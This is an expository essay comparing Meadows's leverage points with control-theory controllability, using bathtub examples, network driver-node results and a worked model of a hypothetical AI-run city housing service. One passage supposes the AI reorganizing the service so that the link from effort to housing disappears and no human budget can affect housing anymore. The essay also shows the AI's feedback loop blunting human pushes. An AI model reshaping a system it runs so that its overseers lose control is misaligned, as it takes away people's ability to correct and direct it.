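# Leverage points and controllability: two ways of finding where a social system can be steered

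## Two ways of finding where a system can be steered

A leverage point is a place in a system where a small change produces a large change in behaviour. The idea belongs to system dynamics, a modelling tradition in which researchers simulate companies, cities and whole economies on a computer. The engineer Jay Forrester founded system dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1950s. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who trained under Forrester, wrote the best-known version of the idea, a ranked list of twelve kinds of places to intervene.

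Control theory, the mathematics behind autopilots and thermostats, uses a narrower concept called controllability. A system is controllable if some input can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Rudolf Kalman gave an exact test for this in the early 1960s, and since 2011 network scientists have applied a test derived from his to food webs, workplaces and online communities. Meadows drew on long experience with models and wrote her advice in words, while control theorists prove theorems from equations, or at least from a map of the system's connections. Both approaches can help people who want to change a large system but can only act on a few parts of it.

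### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

Meadows liked to explain systems with a bathtub. The water in the tub is a stock, a quantity that accumulates. The tap and the drain are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. If the tap delivers 10 litres a minute and the drain takes 8, the tub gains 2 litres a minute, and turning the tap changes the level only gradually. Populations, bank balances and housing behave in the same way. Meadows published her list in the magazine *Whole Earth* in the winter of 1997. The text, which Nonprofit Quarterly has reprinted as *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), describes the US national debt as a negative bathtub, a hole that deepens at the rate of the annual deficit. A stock that is large relative to its flows acts as a buffer, which is why lakes flood less often than rivers.

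A balancing loop, which Meadows calls a "negative" loop, is feedback that pushes a quantity back towards a goal. A bather completes one by watching the water and closing the tap as it nears the right depth. Such a loop needs a goal, a way of detecting departures from it, and a response strong enough to correct them. A thermostat, for example, copes well with a cold day but badly if all the windows are also open. A reinforcing loop, which she calls a "positive" loop, amplifies a change. Money in the bank, for example, earns interest, which adds to the money in the bank. The gain of a loop is how strongly it multiplies a signal each time the signal goes round. For the bank account, the interest rate sets the gain.

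Delays can also make people overshoot a target. Meadows once used a shower in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap, so she got hot water, then cold, then hot again. Suppose a bather wants 100 litres in a tub, the tap runs at 10 litres a minute, and the depth reading is five minutes old. When the reading reaches 100, the tub already holds 150. The bather then opens the drain and overshoots the other way. If the tap ran at 1 litre a minute, the same delay would cause an overshoot of only 5 litres. This is why Meadows insists that a delay matters relative to how fast the stock is changing.

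### A list from a trade meeting

Meadows began the list in a meeting about the new global trade regime: the North American Free Trade Agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and the World Trade Organization. As she tells it, she was quietly angry that people were inventing an enormous new system without knowing how it would behave, and that it pushed for growth whatever the consequences. The safeguards under discussion were weak balancing loops and small adjustments to parameters (the fixed numbers in a model, such as a tax rate), which she thought were "puny". She went to the flip chart and wrote down nine places to intervene in a system, from weakest to strongest.

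Her two accounts of that page differ. In the 1997 essay, material stocks and flows are eighth and the power of self-organization is third. In her 1999 retelling, *Leverage Points: Places to Intervene in a System*, material flows are sixth on the flip chart, above both kinds of feedback loop, and the distribution of power over the rules is third.

The 1999 essay also expanded the list to twelve by giving separate ranks to three items that were already in the 1997 text. In 1997, Meadows had treated delays as a special kind of number and buffers as a special kind of material stock, and had added the power to transcend paradigms as item zero, with an apology. In 1999, buffers ranked just below the physical structure they had been part of, and delays moved from the bottom, where they had been grouped with the numbers, to above that structure. The list below gives the 1999 order from weakest to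 strongest, with examples from the 1997 text.

| Rank in 1999 | Place to intervene | Place in 1997 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Numbers (parameters such as taxes, subsidies and standards) | 9 | The minimum wage |
| 11 | Size of buffers relative to their flows | within 8 | The stock a shop keeps so that shelves do not empty |
| 10 | Physical structure of stocks and flows | 8 | Hungarian roads that sent cross-country traffic through central Budapest |
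| 9 | Length of delays relative to the speed of change | within 9 | The several years it takes to build a power plant |
| 8 | Strength of balancing loops | 7 | Legal protection for whistleblowers |
| 7 | Gain around reinforcing loops | 6 | The birth rate in a growing population |
| 6 | Information flows | 5 | A town that must draw its water downstream of its own waste pipe |
| 5 | Rules | 4 | A college where the students grade the teachers |
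| 4 | Self-organization, the power to change the system's own structure | 3 | Biological evolution, which needs a varied stock of DNA |
| 3 | Goals | 2 | Ronald Reagan's aim of getting government off people's backs |
| 2 | Paradigms, the shared assumptions from which goals and rules arise | 1 | The belief that a person can own land |
| 1 | The power to transcend paradigms | 0 | Someone who holds that no paradigm is true and picks one to suit a purpose |

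In the upper half of the list, an item usually outranks another because it determines the other. Self-organization ranks above rules because a system that can reorganize itself can rewrite its rules, as well as its feedback loops and physical structure. Goals rank higher still because everything below them is adjusted to serve the goal of the whole system, and paradigms rank above goals because goals arise from them. Reinforcing loops rank above balancing loops for a different reason. Meadows prefers slowing a reinforcing loop to strengthening the balancing loops around it, much as a speeding driver should slow down rather than ask for better brakes, because slower growth gives every corrective mechanism time to work.

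### What the ranking measures

Delays, buffers and physical structure sit near the bottom of Meadows's list largely because they are hard to change. She writes that delay length "would be a high leverage point" if people could change delays more easily, but power plants, children and forests take as long as they take. She sees leverage, "sometimes magical", in changing the size of buffers, but says they are mostly physical objects and hard to alter. The capacity of a dam, for example, is cast in concrete. She also says that physical structure can have an enormous effect on how a system operates, but that rebuilding it is slow and expensive.

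Numbers rank below them for the opposite reason, which is that they are easy to change. Meadows guesses that about 95 percent of attention goes to numbers, and she thinks this attention achieves little. For example, central banks adjust interest rates, but business cycles continue.

If difficulty counts against delays, it should count against paradigms too. Meadows concedes that one could call paradigms harder to change than anything else and put them last. She replies that changing a paradigm involves nothing physical, expensive or even slow, since a single person can come to see the world differently in a millisecond. That is true of one person, but the paradigm in her list is the one a society shares, and she says in the same passage that societies resist challenges to their paradigm harder than any other kind of change. Near the end of the essay she says more generally that the higher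 the leverage point, the more the system resists changing it. So paradigms and delays both have large effects and are very hard to change, yet she ranks them seven places apart.

A low rank on the list may mean that a change would do little, as with most numbers, or that it would do a great deal but is hard to bring about. A planner who has the power to shorten a delay, say by issuing permits in a week instead of a year, should ignore its low rank, because the reason for it no longer applies. Scoring effect and ease separately would have distinguished these cases.

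A small change at a leverage point is supposed to have a large effect, but it is also unclear how to measure the size of some changes. A small change in a tax rate is easy to define, but nobody knows what one percent of a paradigm would be. Converting a whole society to a new view of property or growth is a large change, so a large effect would not be evidence of leverage.

None of this would have surprised Meadows much. She calls the order "slithery" and the list tentative, and says that every item has exceptions and that the list is an invitation to think more broadly, not a recipe. The most important exception is that a parameter becomes a leverage point when it moves into a range that sets off something higher on the list. An interest rate or birth rate, for instance, sets the gain around a reinforcing loop, and the goal of a system may itself be a number. In some systems a tiny change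 in a parameter tips orderly behaviour into chaos. Meadows thinks such critical numbers are rarer than people suppose, because most systems have evolved or been designed to stay out of the sensitive ranges. The essay gives no count or survey to establish how rare they are.

### The rank test

Control theorists would write the bathtub as an equation. For a system of any size the standard form is

dx/dt = Ax + Bu

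Here x is the state, the list of n quantities that describe the system at a given moment, and u is the input, the signal or signals someone can use to act on it. The matrix A gives how strongly each quantity affects each of the others, and B shows which quantities the input reaches directly. It helps to measure everything as a departure from its usual level, so that a negative input means turning the tap down a little rather than drawing water out through it.

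Take two tubs, one above the other. A tap feeds the upper tub. Each minute a tenth of the water in the upper tub runs into the lower one, and a fifth of the water in the lower one runs away:

dx₁/dt = −0.1x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = 0.1x₁ − 0.2x₂

Kalman's rank test shows whether the tap alone can bring the two tubs to any pair of levels. A linear system with n states is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, ..., A^(n−1)B] has rank n, which means that n of its columns are linearly independent. With two states, the only columns are B and AB. B is (1, 0) because the tap acts on the upper tub alone. AB is (−0.1, 0.1) because the upper tub then loses some of that water to the lower tub. Neither column is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable.

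In *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, a review of the field, Liu and Barabási (2015) show why the test works by writing out the later state of a system that starts at rest. Whatever the input, that state is a weighted sum of B, AB, A²B and so on. The terms from AⁿB onwards add no new direction, so if the first n terms leave a direction out, no input can push the system that way.

Suppose instead that the tubs stand side by side, one tap pours equally into both, and each loses a tenth of its water a minute. Then B is (1, 1) and AB is (−0.1, −0.1), a multiple of B, so the rank is 1 and the system is not controllable. The tap cannot affect the difference between the two levels, because it always adds the same amount to both tubs. If one tub starts fuller, the gap shrinks by a tenth every minute however the tap is set.

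Suppose the second tub loses 11 percent a minute instead of 10. AB becomes (−0.1, −0.11), the columns are independent again, and the system passes. But almost nothing has changed in practice, because both tubs, starting from equal levels, would have to stand 100 litres above normal before the gap between them grew by one litre a minute. The rank test gives only a yes or no, and the yes here is of almost no practical use, so engineers also compute control energy, the smallest total squared input needed to reach a given state.

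Controllability is also weaker than it sounds, because a system can pass Kalman's test even if a policy could bring it to its target but not hold it there. In the first pair of tubs, someone could run the tap hard and then throttle it so that, at one instant, the upper tub is at its usual level and the lower one is 10 litres above normal. They could not keep both tubs at those levels, because the lower tub's inflow must match its outflow, which at 10 litres above normal requires the upper tub to stay 20 litres up.

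On the other hand, the property covers some systems that look hopeless to control. Liu and Barabási work through the example of balancing a stick on the palm of a hand. The system has two states, the position and speed of the top of the stick, and one input, the position of the hand. The stick falls over if left alone, but the system still passes the test, at least for small tilts, where the linear equations are a fair approximation. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, point out that in a controllable system a feedback rule that sets the input from the current state can change the dynamics arbitrarily, and in particular can stabilize what was unstable. In Meadows's vocabulary, someone who knows the current state can add a balancing loop of whatever strength is needed.

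A system is observable if someone can work out its full state from what they measure over time. The test is the same as for controllability, but with the arrows reversed. If C records what the instruments measure, the system is observable exactly when the rows C, CA, ..., CA^(n−1) have rank n. In the stacked tubs, a gauge on the lower tub gives the rows (0, 1) and (0.1, −0.2), which are independent, because changes in the lower level show how much water is arriving from above. A gauge on the upper tub gives (1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), which are not independent, because nothing flows back up from the lower tub and so its level doesn't affect the upper one. The tap therefore belongs on the upper tub and the gauge on the lower one. Observability is a mathematical counterpart to Meadows's remark that missing feedback is a common cause of malfunction, and the rank test also identifies which measurement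 would be enough.

### Control from the wiring alone

Few people who study a social system know numbers like 0.1 and 0.2. They may know only who reports to whom, or which factor influences which. In 1974 the control theorist C.-T. Lin showed what can be concluded about controllability from the links alone. He treated every entry of A and B as either a fixed zero (no link) or a free non-zero number (a link of unknown strength). A system is structurally controllable if some choice of strengths makes it pass Kalman's test, and then it passes for almost all choices. The exceptions require an exact coincidence, like the equal drains of the side-by-side tubs, which a slight change to one drain would remove.

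Lin also showed how to check structural controllability from the diagram, without calculating any ranks. A system fails if some node is out of reach, with no chain of arrows leading to it from any input. It also fails if the diagram contains a dilation, a group of nodes with fewer nodes and inputs pointing at it than it has members. Liu and Barabási describe a dilation as having more subordinates than superiors. The smallest case is a boss with two subordinates who never talk to each other. Whatever the boss sends out moves both subordinates in a fixed proportion, so nobody can set them independently by talking to the boss.

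An analyst can use this to check whether a given set of inputs is enough, but not to find the smallest set. Trying every combination is impractical for a large network, since N nodes allow 2^N − 1 of them. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, solved that problem with a tool from graph theory called maximum matching. A maximum matching is the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node and no two end at the same node. A node is matched if one of these links points at it. The unmatched nodes are the driver nodes, the variables that must receive their own inputs for the whole network to be controllable. If every node is matched, one driver is still necessary, and any node will do.

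In a path of four nodes, x₁ → x₂ → x₃ → x₄, no two links share a start or an end, so all three belong to the matching. Only x₁ is unmatched, and one input there controls the whole path. If the same four nodes form a star, with x₁ pointing at x₂, x₃ and x₄, all three links start at x₁, so the matching can hold only one of them. This leaves x₁ and any two of the other nodes unmatched. The star therefore needs three drivers and the path needs one, though both have the same number of nodes and links. Roughly, this is because a node can pass on only one independent signal, however many links leave it.

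If we add a link from x₂ to x₃ to the star, the matching can include both x₁ → x₂ and x₂ → x₃, and the number of drivers falls from three to two. If the nodes are a manager and three staff, the new link is a line of communication between two colleagues, which Meadows would classify as an information flow. She would expect such a link to matter, and in this diagram we can calculate exactly how it changes the number of drivers.

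Liu, Slotine and Barabási applied the method to several dozen real networks. Gene regulatory networks needed inputs at around 80 percent of their nodes, while a network of 77 people in a manufacturing company needed only one driver. Among networks of trust, the share of nodes needed varied widely, from 4.5 percent for the technology site Slashdot to 55 percent for the review site Epinions and 67 percent for votes among Wikipedia editors. Sparse networks with very unequal numbers of links were the hardest to control. When the researchers shuffled who was connected to whom but kept every node's count of incoming and outgoing links, the number of drivers mostly stayed about the same. They concluded that these counts largely determine how many drivers a network needs. Slashdot was a conspicuous exception, with its share rising from 4.5 to 28 percent.

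They also found that driver nodes tend to avoid the hubs, the nodes with the most links. This is not a reason to ignore well-connected people, because a node can be a driver without influencing anyone. In the star, two of the three drivers influence nobody. They need their own inputs because full control requires being able to set every node separately, and no other node can do that for them. A driver node is therefore different from a leverage point, and may well be the opposite of one. Liu and Barabási describe a measure closer to leverage, control centrality, which is the number of dimensions of the state that one node can control on its own. The head of the four-node path scores 4, the hub of the star scores 2, and any outer node of the star scores 1.

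Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics behind the driver counts but reject one of its assumptions. In the 2011 calculations, a node keeps its value unless another node changes it, except where the network data happen to include a link from a node to itself. Most real quantities fade or recover by themselves, as when animals die, molecules decay or neurons return to their resting rate. Giving each node its own decay rate adds a link from that node to itself. These links alone form a complete matching, so the minimum number of independent inputs drops to one for every network. The star then needs a single input at the hub, provided the three outer nodes decay at different rates. Cowan and colleagues call this conclusion true but "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks, and take it as a reason to doubt the whole approach. They would rather ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable,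 as the two tubs with drains of 10 and 11 percent are.

A single input may also need connections to many nodes. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) separates driver nodes from driven nodes, the ones that actually receive a signal. It notes that when the matching consists only of links from nodes to themselves, the one input has to be wired to all n nodes. Cowan and colleagues reduce the wiring to the smallest set of nodes from which all others can be reached, but that set can still be large.

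Liu and Barabási later gave a partial answer. If all nodes decay at the same rate, the number of drivers is the same as with no decay, so the star again needs three. The number falls as the rates become more varied. The original figures therefore hold for networks of near-identical parts, but the wiring diagram, which was supposed to be sufficient, has to be combined with some knowledge of how each node behaves on its own. The wiring diagram also depends on who draws it. Cowan and colleagues observe that the food webs in the 2011 study have a link for "carnivore eats herbivore" and none for "herbivore is eaten by carnivore", though each population affects the other.

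### Three questions for either method

Neither method necessarily yields a specific intervention. "Strengthen the balancing loops" could cover hundreds of measures, such as protecting whistleblowers by law, and someone still has to choose among them. A list of driver nodes looks more definite because it names variables, but a variable such as "public trust" is of little use to a government that has no means of setting it.

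People also need to know which way to push, and how hard. Meadows repeats Forrester's favourite story, that managers usually know where the leverage point in their company is but push it the wrong way. Her list does little to prevent this mistake, because by her own account a buffer can be too small or too large, and a delay too long or too short, without changing its rank. Structural controllability ignores the signs and strengths of links, so it cannot show which way or how hard to push. With the full numerical matrices A and B, a control engineer can calculate both, as long as the model holds.

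Meadows's ranking is hard to refute. If a change in a tax rate transforms an economy, a defender can reply that the tax must have set off something higher on the list, and this reply is always available because every item has exceptions. Experiments cannot refute Kalman's theorem, which is a proof about equations, but someone can test the equations by applying the input and comparing the result with the prediction. A claim of structural controllability is harder to test. It holds for almost any strengths the links might have, including strengths at which no practical push would visibly move the system, so an experiment in which nothing happened would not contradict it.

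## A worked example: an AI-run housing service

A system can pass every test of controllability even when no feasible intervention would move it. Two equations are enough to calculate how large this gap between theory and practice can be. In this example, an AI system runs a city's housing service and decides how to spend staff hours, inspections and payments to landlords. The example is hypothetical, and its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy rather than fitted to a real city.

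Let x₁ be the service's effort and x₂ the number of people housed, both as departures from their normal levels. The input u is a push on the effort, such as an addition to the budget:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + u

dx₂/dt = a·x₁ − x₂

The number a is the strength of the link from effort to housing. When nothing holds effort and housing away from their normal levels, both drift back, and any departure shrinks by about 63 percent in each unit of time. In this example, time is measured in years and x₂ in thousands of people.

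Kalman's rank test uses the matrix with columns B = (1, 0) and AB = (−1, a), which has determinant a. For any nonzero a, the rank is therefore 2 and the system is controllable. This is true at a = 1 and also at a = 0.000001, where extra effort houses almost nobody.

### The least energy

*Controlling complex networks* (Yan, Ren and colleagues, 2012) measures the effort of control as control energy, the squared input added up over time. In a housing service, a push twice as hard for the same time takes four times the control energy, which is unrelated to electricity use.

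Suppose someone gives the effort a brief push of size one and then waits for a time s. By then the extra effort has faded to e^(−s), and along the way it has raised the number housed by a·s·e^(−s). The controllability Gramian is a matrix that collects the products of these responses over all waiting times:

W = ∫ e^(At) B Bᵀ e^(Aᵀt) dt

If the city has as long as it likes, the integral runs from zero to infinity and the entries are

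W₁₁ = ∫ e^(−2s) ds = 1/2

W₁₂ = ∫ a·s·e^(−2s) ds = a/4

W₂₂ = ∫ a²·s²·e^(−2s) ds = a²/4

The least energy that takes a system from its normal state to a state v is vᵀW⁻¹v, a formula that Baggio (2023) credits to 1963 work by Kalman, Ho and Narendra. For v = (0, 1), the number of people housed is one unit above normal and effort is back at its usual level. The least energy is then the bottom right entry of W⁻¹, which is W₁₁ divided by the determinant of W. Since W₁₁ = 1/2 and the determinant is a²/8 − a²/16 = a²/16, the least energy is (1/2) ÷ (a²/16) = 8/a².

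| Strength of the link, a | Rank | Least energy to reach (0, 1) | Constant push that keeps x₂ at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 800 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 80,000 | 100 |

The rank is the same in every row, but the energy rises ten-thousandfold. The last column is included because the city can reach (0, 1) but not hold it, as with the stacked tubs. To keep x₂ at 1, it has to keep the effort 1/a above normal permanently.

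Yan and colleagues also give a formula for the input that uses the least energy. In this model, with s years left before the deadline, that input is (4/a)(2s − 1)e^(−s), and integrating its square gives 8/a² again. At a = 0.1 the input peaks at about 18 units one and a half years before the deadline. It turns negative in the last six months and ends at −40, because the surplus effort has to reach zero at the same moment the number housed reaches its target. No city would run a budget this way, even though any other input that met the target would use more energy.

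The city may only need x₂ to reach 1 and not care where effort ends up. The least energy is then 1/W₂₂, or 4/a², which is half the energy needed when effort also has a target. In larger networks the reduction can be much larger. *Energy Scaling of Targeted Optimal Control of Complex Networks* (2016) reports that the minimum energy falls exponentially as the number of variables with a target decreases. It also says that controlling every node is often unfeasible and ultimately unnecessary.

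A deadline increases the energy needed. If the city has only one year, the least energy to reach (0, 1) is about 34/a² instead of 8/a². For very short deadlines T, it approaches 12/(a²T³), so halving the time multiplies the energy by eight. Yan and colleagues simulated a network of 20 nodes with a single input and found that, for short deadlines, the worst-case energy rose with roughly the 36th power of 1/T, so halving the time would multiply it by nearly 70 billion.

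The table looks somewhat worse than it is because energy is calculated by squaring the push. A link ten times weaker requires a push ten times larger at every moment, which makes the energy a hundred times larger. If the city's costs are proportional to the size of the push, each row costs only ten times as much as the one above. The value of *a* also depends on units, since counting people in hundreds instead of thousands would multiply it by ten. Energies are therefore comparable only between cases that use the same units. Ranks do not depend on units, but they contain no information about cost.

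### Possible control and affordable control

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, give a starker case, a chain of n nodes in which each node passes half its value to the next at every step and only the first node has an input. The chain passes the rank test at any length, but the energy needed to reach the hardest state of size one is 4^(n−1), which is 4 for two nodes and 262,144 for ten.

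They propose to measure controllability by the smallest eigenvalue of the Gramian, because its inverse is this worst-case energy. In the housing model at a = 0.1 the inverse is 802, so (0, 1) is nearly the hardest state of its size to reach. The easiest state of that size takes about 2 units of energy and consists almost entirely of extra effort. A city that judged its control by how readily the service's effort responded would greatly overestimate its control over housing.

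Real networks often have the same weakness. *The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) tested a large number of them and found that most were structurally controllable but took enormous energy to control. That energy grew exponentially with the length of the longest chain of nodes along which control had to travel. *Energy-Aware Controllability of Complex Networks* (Zampieri, 2023) describes structural controllability as hiding a kind of uncontrollability in large networks.

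The energy needed to control a network also depends on the strength of its links and on where the inputs are placed. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026), a survey of control with few inputs, describes a ring whose links are suitably stronger in one direction than the other. A single input can control it with an energy that stays bounded however many nodes it has. The survey also describes a study of brain networks with 90 regions, in which an input at one region was enough for structural controllability, but the energy varied by orders of magnitude with the choice of region. Well-placed inputs at about a tenth of the regions needed about as little energy as inputs at all 90.

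More inputs help in the housing model too. Suppose the city council keeps the right to place households itself, which adds a second input w directly to x₂:

dx₂/dt = a·x₁ − x₂ + w

The least energy to reach (0, 1) becomes 8/(4 + a²). At a = 0.1 this is about 2 instead of 800, and it stays at 2 even if the link from effort to housing is broken. The comparison assumes that a unit of w is as hard for the council to apply as a unit of u, which could easily be wrong. For Meadows, a decision about who may place households is a change of rules, which the equations represent as a new column in B.

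Buffers also affect how much energy control takes. Suppose households stay in their homes longer, so that a deviation in x₂ fades at a rate d instead of 1. The least energy is then 2d(1 + d)²/a², which at a = 0.1 and d = 0.1 is about 24 instead of 800. A smaller push can fill a stock that empties slowly, because less leaks away in the meantime. In *Minimum energy control for complex networks*, Lindmark and Altafini (2016) show more generally that complete control takes less energy the closer a network's natural patterns of movement are to neither growing nor fading. The drawback is that a housing shortfall also takes ten times as long to fade by itself.

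### A target against a push

So far u has come entirely from outside. Now let the AI compare the number housed with a target r and add k(r − x₂) to the effort, while humans add a push v of their own:

u = k(r − x₂) + v

This is a balancing loop, and k sets its strength. When everything has settled, neither quantity is changing, so the second equation gives x₁ = x₂/a. Putting this into the first equation gives

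x₂ = (ak·r + a·v) / (1 + ak)

At a = 0.1 and k = 90, this is x₂ = 0.9r + 0.01v. Raising the AI's target by one unit eventually raises the number housed by 0.9, while a one-unit push by the humans raises it by 0.01. Without the AI, the same push would raise it by 0.1. The difference arises because the loop offsets nine-tenths of any outside influence on housing, including deliberate ones.

The system remains controllable by v throughout. The loop adds an entry of −k to A, but AB is still (−1, a), so the determinant is still a. People who know x₂ can always add k·x₂ to their push and cancel the AI's response to it, which is why feedback of this kind never changes the rank. But the loop makes control take more energy. With r at zero, the minimum energy for v to reach (0, 1) rises from 800 to 4,400. To keep x₂ at 1, the humans need a constant push of 100 instead of 10, which takes a hundred times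 as much energy per year.

Meadows ranks goals far above numbers, and in this case the model's results match that ranking. But the ratio between the two effects, 0.9 to 0.01, is k, because a target and a push enter the same equation at the same place and only the target is multiplied by k. At k = 0.5, a unit of push would have twice the effect of a unit of target.

Her ranking of goals above balancing loops also depends on k, and it clearly holds only when the loop is already strong enough to come close to its goal. Doubling the target doubles its contribution to x₂. Doubling k raises that contribution only from 0.9r to 0.95r when k = 90, but from 0.09r to 0.17r when k = 1, which is nearly as good as doubling the target.

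Li (2020), in *Structural Control Analysis of System Dynamics Models*, gives a test for telling inputs from parameters. A number that comes from outside the model is an input if its effect on each stock's rate of change is the same whatever the levels of the stocks. Otherwise it is a parameter. Raising r by one always adds k to the rate of change of effort, so r is an input. Raising k by one adds r − x₂, which depends on how many people already have homes, so k is a parameter. In a standard model of stock management, Li finds that the desired stock is an input and the time allowed for adjusting the stock is a parameter.

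By this test, a goal and a budget are the same kind of thing, although Meadows ranks goals third from the top of her list and would put a budget at the bottom. One is much more powerful than the other because of the AI's loop and because of who is allowed to set r. Li also writes that changing a parameter doesn't change the levels at which the stocks settle, but in the housing model changing k does.

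### Late figures

Suppose the AI works from housing figures that are out of date by a time τ. It may then correct an error that has already passed, as the bather did with the delayed reading. The loop still settles if the delay is below a certain limit. At that limit, it oscillates without growing or fading, at a frequency of ω radians per unit of time, so a wave that travels once round the loop returns the same size. The two stocks and the AI's response together multiply the wave's size by ak/(1 + ω²). With ak = 9, this equals 1 when ω = √8, or about 2.83.

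The wave also has to come back half a cycle (3.14 radians) late, because a correction that late adds to the error instead of reducing it. The two stocks delay the wave by 2·arctan(2.83), or 2.46 radians, so the measurement lag has to supply the remaining 0.68. That takes a lag of 0.68 ÷ 2.83, or about 0.24 years, which is roughly three months. If the figures are older than that, the number housed swings by ever larger amounts.

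| Strength of the AI's response, k | Settled effect of one unit of r | Longest lag before the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | No limit |
| 20 | 0.67 | 1.57 |
| 40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.24 |

A strong response brings the service close to its target but only works with fresh figures. The city can fix the problem by updating its housing register more often or by lowering k. Speeding up a register is much easier than speeding up the construction of a power plant, so Meadows's reason for ranking delays low does not apply here. The table does support her view that a delay should be judged against the speed of the system, since the faster the loop reacts, the shorter the delay it can have.

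The rank test does not detect any of this, because the lag appears in neither A nor B. Li treats every delay as a hidden stock that the analyst must draw explicitly. In one of Li's examples, a diagram appears structurally controllable until the analyst draws the stock behind a delay, which creates a dilation.

### Losses that feed on themselves

Now remove the AI's loop and suppose instead that landlords join the scheme when it grows and leave when it shrinks. A departure in the number housed then grows by itself, which makes this a reinforcing loop with gain g:

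dx₂/dt = a·x₁ + g·x₂

Suppose also that the city's budget allows u to lie only between −1 and 1. It is useful to follow the combination z = x₂ + a·x₁/(1 + g), because the effort terms cancel and leave

dz/dt = g·z + a·u/(1 + g)

The first term drives z away from normal, and the city can outweigh it only if the absolute value of g·z is less than a/(1 + g). If effort starts at its normal level, z equals x₂, so the city can recover only from departures smaller than a/(g(1 + g)).

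At a = 0.1, this limit is 1.9 for g = 0.05 and 0.13 for g = 0.5. Since x₂ is in thousands, the city could recover from a shortfall of up to 1,900 people in the first case and 130 in the second. A shortfall above the limit grows however the city uses its budget. The rank is 2 in both cases because the test allows inputs of any size.

The gain also determines how long people can wait before they act. A shortfall of 100 people takes 59 years to pass the limit at g = 0.05, but about seven months at g = 0.5.

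The model supports Meadows's preference for slowing a reinforcing loop. For any values of a and g, doubling the largest possible push doubles the limit, while halving g more than doubles it. Halving g from 0.5 raises the limit from 0.13 to 0.32, but halving it from 0.05 raises the limit from 1.90 to 3.90, which is barely better than doubling the push.

### A missing gauge and a missing link

Services often report what they do instead of what they achieve. Suppose the city can measure the effort x₁ but not the number housed, while landlords join and leave as before. C is then (1, 0) and CA is (−1, 0), so the observability matrix has rank 1 instead of 2. Effort does not depend on how many people have homes, so the readings are the same whether the number housed is rising or falling.

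No feedback rule can stabilize x₂ in this situation, even with an unlimited budget. Two cities with identical effort but slightly different numbers of people housed would get identical readings, so any rule that relies on those readings would prescribe the same intervention for both. The difference between them would therefore grow as e^(gt) regardless of the rule. At most one of the two could return to normal, and nobody in either city could know which.

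If the city measures x₂ instead, C is (0, 1) and CA is (a, g), so the rank is 2. As long as the city can push hard enough and g is below 1, the rule u = −k·x₂ brings the number housed back to normal whenever k is greater than g/a, which is 5 when a = 0.1 and g = 0.5. Measuring x₂ therefore makes an impossible task routine, which fits Meadows's view that information flows matter more than the strength of the loops. In the original model, where housing drifts back to normal by itself, failing to measure x₂ does much less damage, because the difference between the two cities shrinks as e^(−t).

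So far we have assumed that the link from effort to housing stays in place. An AI system free to reorganize the service could remove it, for instance by moving all its staff from finding homes to processing applications. Then a is zero, AB is (−1, 0), which is a multiple of B, and the rank falls to 1. The city can still set the effort to any level, but no budget, however large, will affect housing. Only a new link or another input, such as the council's own placements, restores control.

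*Encoding Impact of Network Modification on Controllability via Edge Centrality Matrix* (2021) develops tools for the related problem of measuring how much each link matters to controllability when the inputs stay the same. In the housing model, the least energy is 8/a², so weakening the link by 1 percent raises the energy by about 2 percent. The rank does not change until the link is completely gone, so a city that monitored only the rank would learn of the problem after it had lost control.

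### The twelve places in the language of control theory

Most of Meadows's twelve places have some counterpart in the equations. The table lists them in her 1999 order, from weakest to strongest. It uses a = 0.1 unless it gives another value.

| Place to intervene | Formal counterpart | In the housing model | What depends on the numbers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12. Numbers | Values in A and B, or a constant input | Without the AI, a constant push of 1 raises x₂ by 0.1 | The size of the effect, which equals a |
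| 11. Buffers | How slowly a stock fades, on the diagonal of A | Fading at a tenth of the rate cuts the energy from 800 to 24 | The size of the saving |
| 10. Physical structure | Which entries of A are non-zero | Effort affects housing only if a is not zero | Nothing |
| 9. Delays | A lag in the feedback law, or extra stocks | At k = 90, the loop is unstable above a lag of 0.24 | Whether any lag is harmful |
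| 8. Balancing loops | The strength k of the feedback law | Raising k from 90 to 180 moves x₂ from 0.9r to 0.95r | Whether k matters less than r |
| 7. Reinforcing loops | A pattern in A that grows by itself, here at rate g | The recoverable range falls from 1.9 to 0.13 as g rises from 0.05 to 0.5 | The margin over a larger push |
| 6. Information flows | The measurements C | Without a gauge on x₂, no feedback stabilizes it | Whether x₂ needs stabilizing, which requires g above zero |
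| 5. Rules | The pattern of B, and limits on inputs | A right to place households cuts the energy from 800 to 2 | The relative cost of the two inputs |
| 4. Self-organization | Changes to the pattern of A and B that the system makes itself | Removing the link lowers the rank from 2 to 1 | Nothing |
| 3. Goals | The target r in the feedback law | At k = 90, a unit of r moves x₂ by 0.9 and a unit of v by 0.01 | The ratio, which equals k |
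| 2. Paradigms | The choice of model, a poor match | No result | Not applicable |
| 1. Power to transcend paradigms | None, beyond a readiness to change models | No result | Not applicable |

The order of these places varies with the values in the equations. Meadows ranks delays and goals six positions apart, for example. At k = 90 and a lag of 0.3, the service never settles, so a better target is of little use until someone shortens the lag or weakens the response. At k = 10, the lag cannot destabilize the loop, and changing the target is more useful. Someone can work out which case applies from a, k and the lag, but not from the ranking or the rank test.

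Self-organization has only a partial counterpart in control theory. An analyst can use control theory to compare the service before and after it loses a link, but the two equations don't describe how or why an AI system would remove one. The analyst would need another equation for how the coefficient a changes, which would make the model nonlinear because a multiplies x₁.

The match fails altogether for paradigms. Every figure in the table comes from a model that already treats effort and people housed as the quantities that matter. If the city came to believe that a housing service should be judged by how many people still have a home five years later, or that the real problem is the level of rents, it would need a model with different state variables, and x₂ might not be among them. The energy 8/a² measures how hard it is to move between states within one model, and there is no comparable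 measure for changing the model itself.

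## Meadows's own examples: city housing, electricity meters and factory emissions

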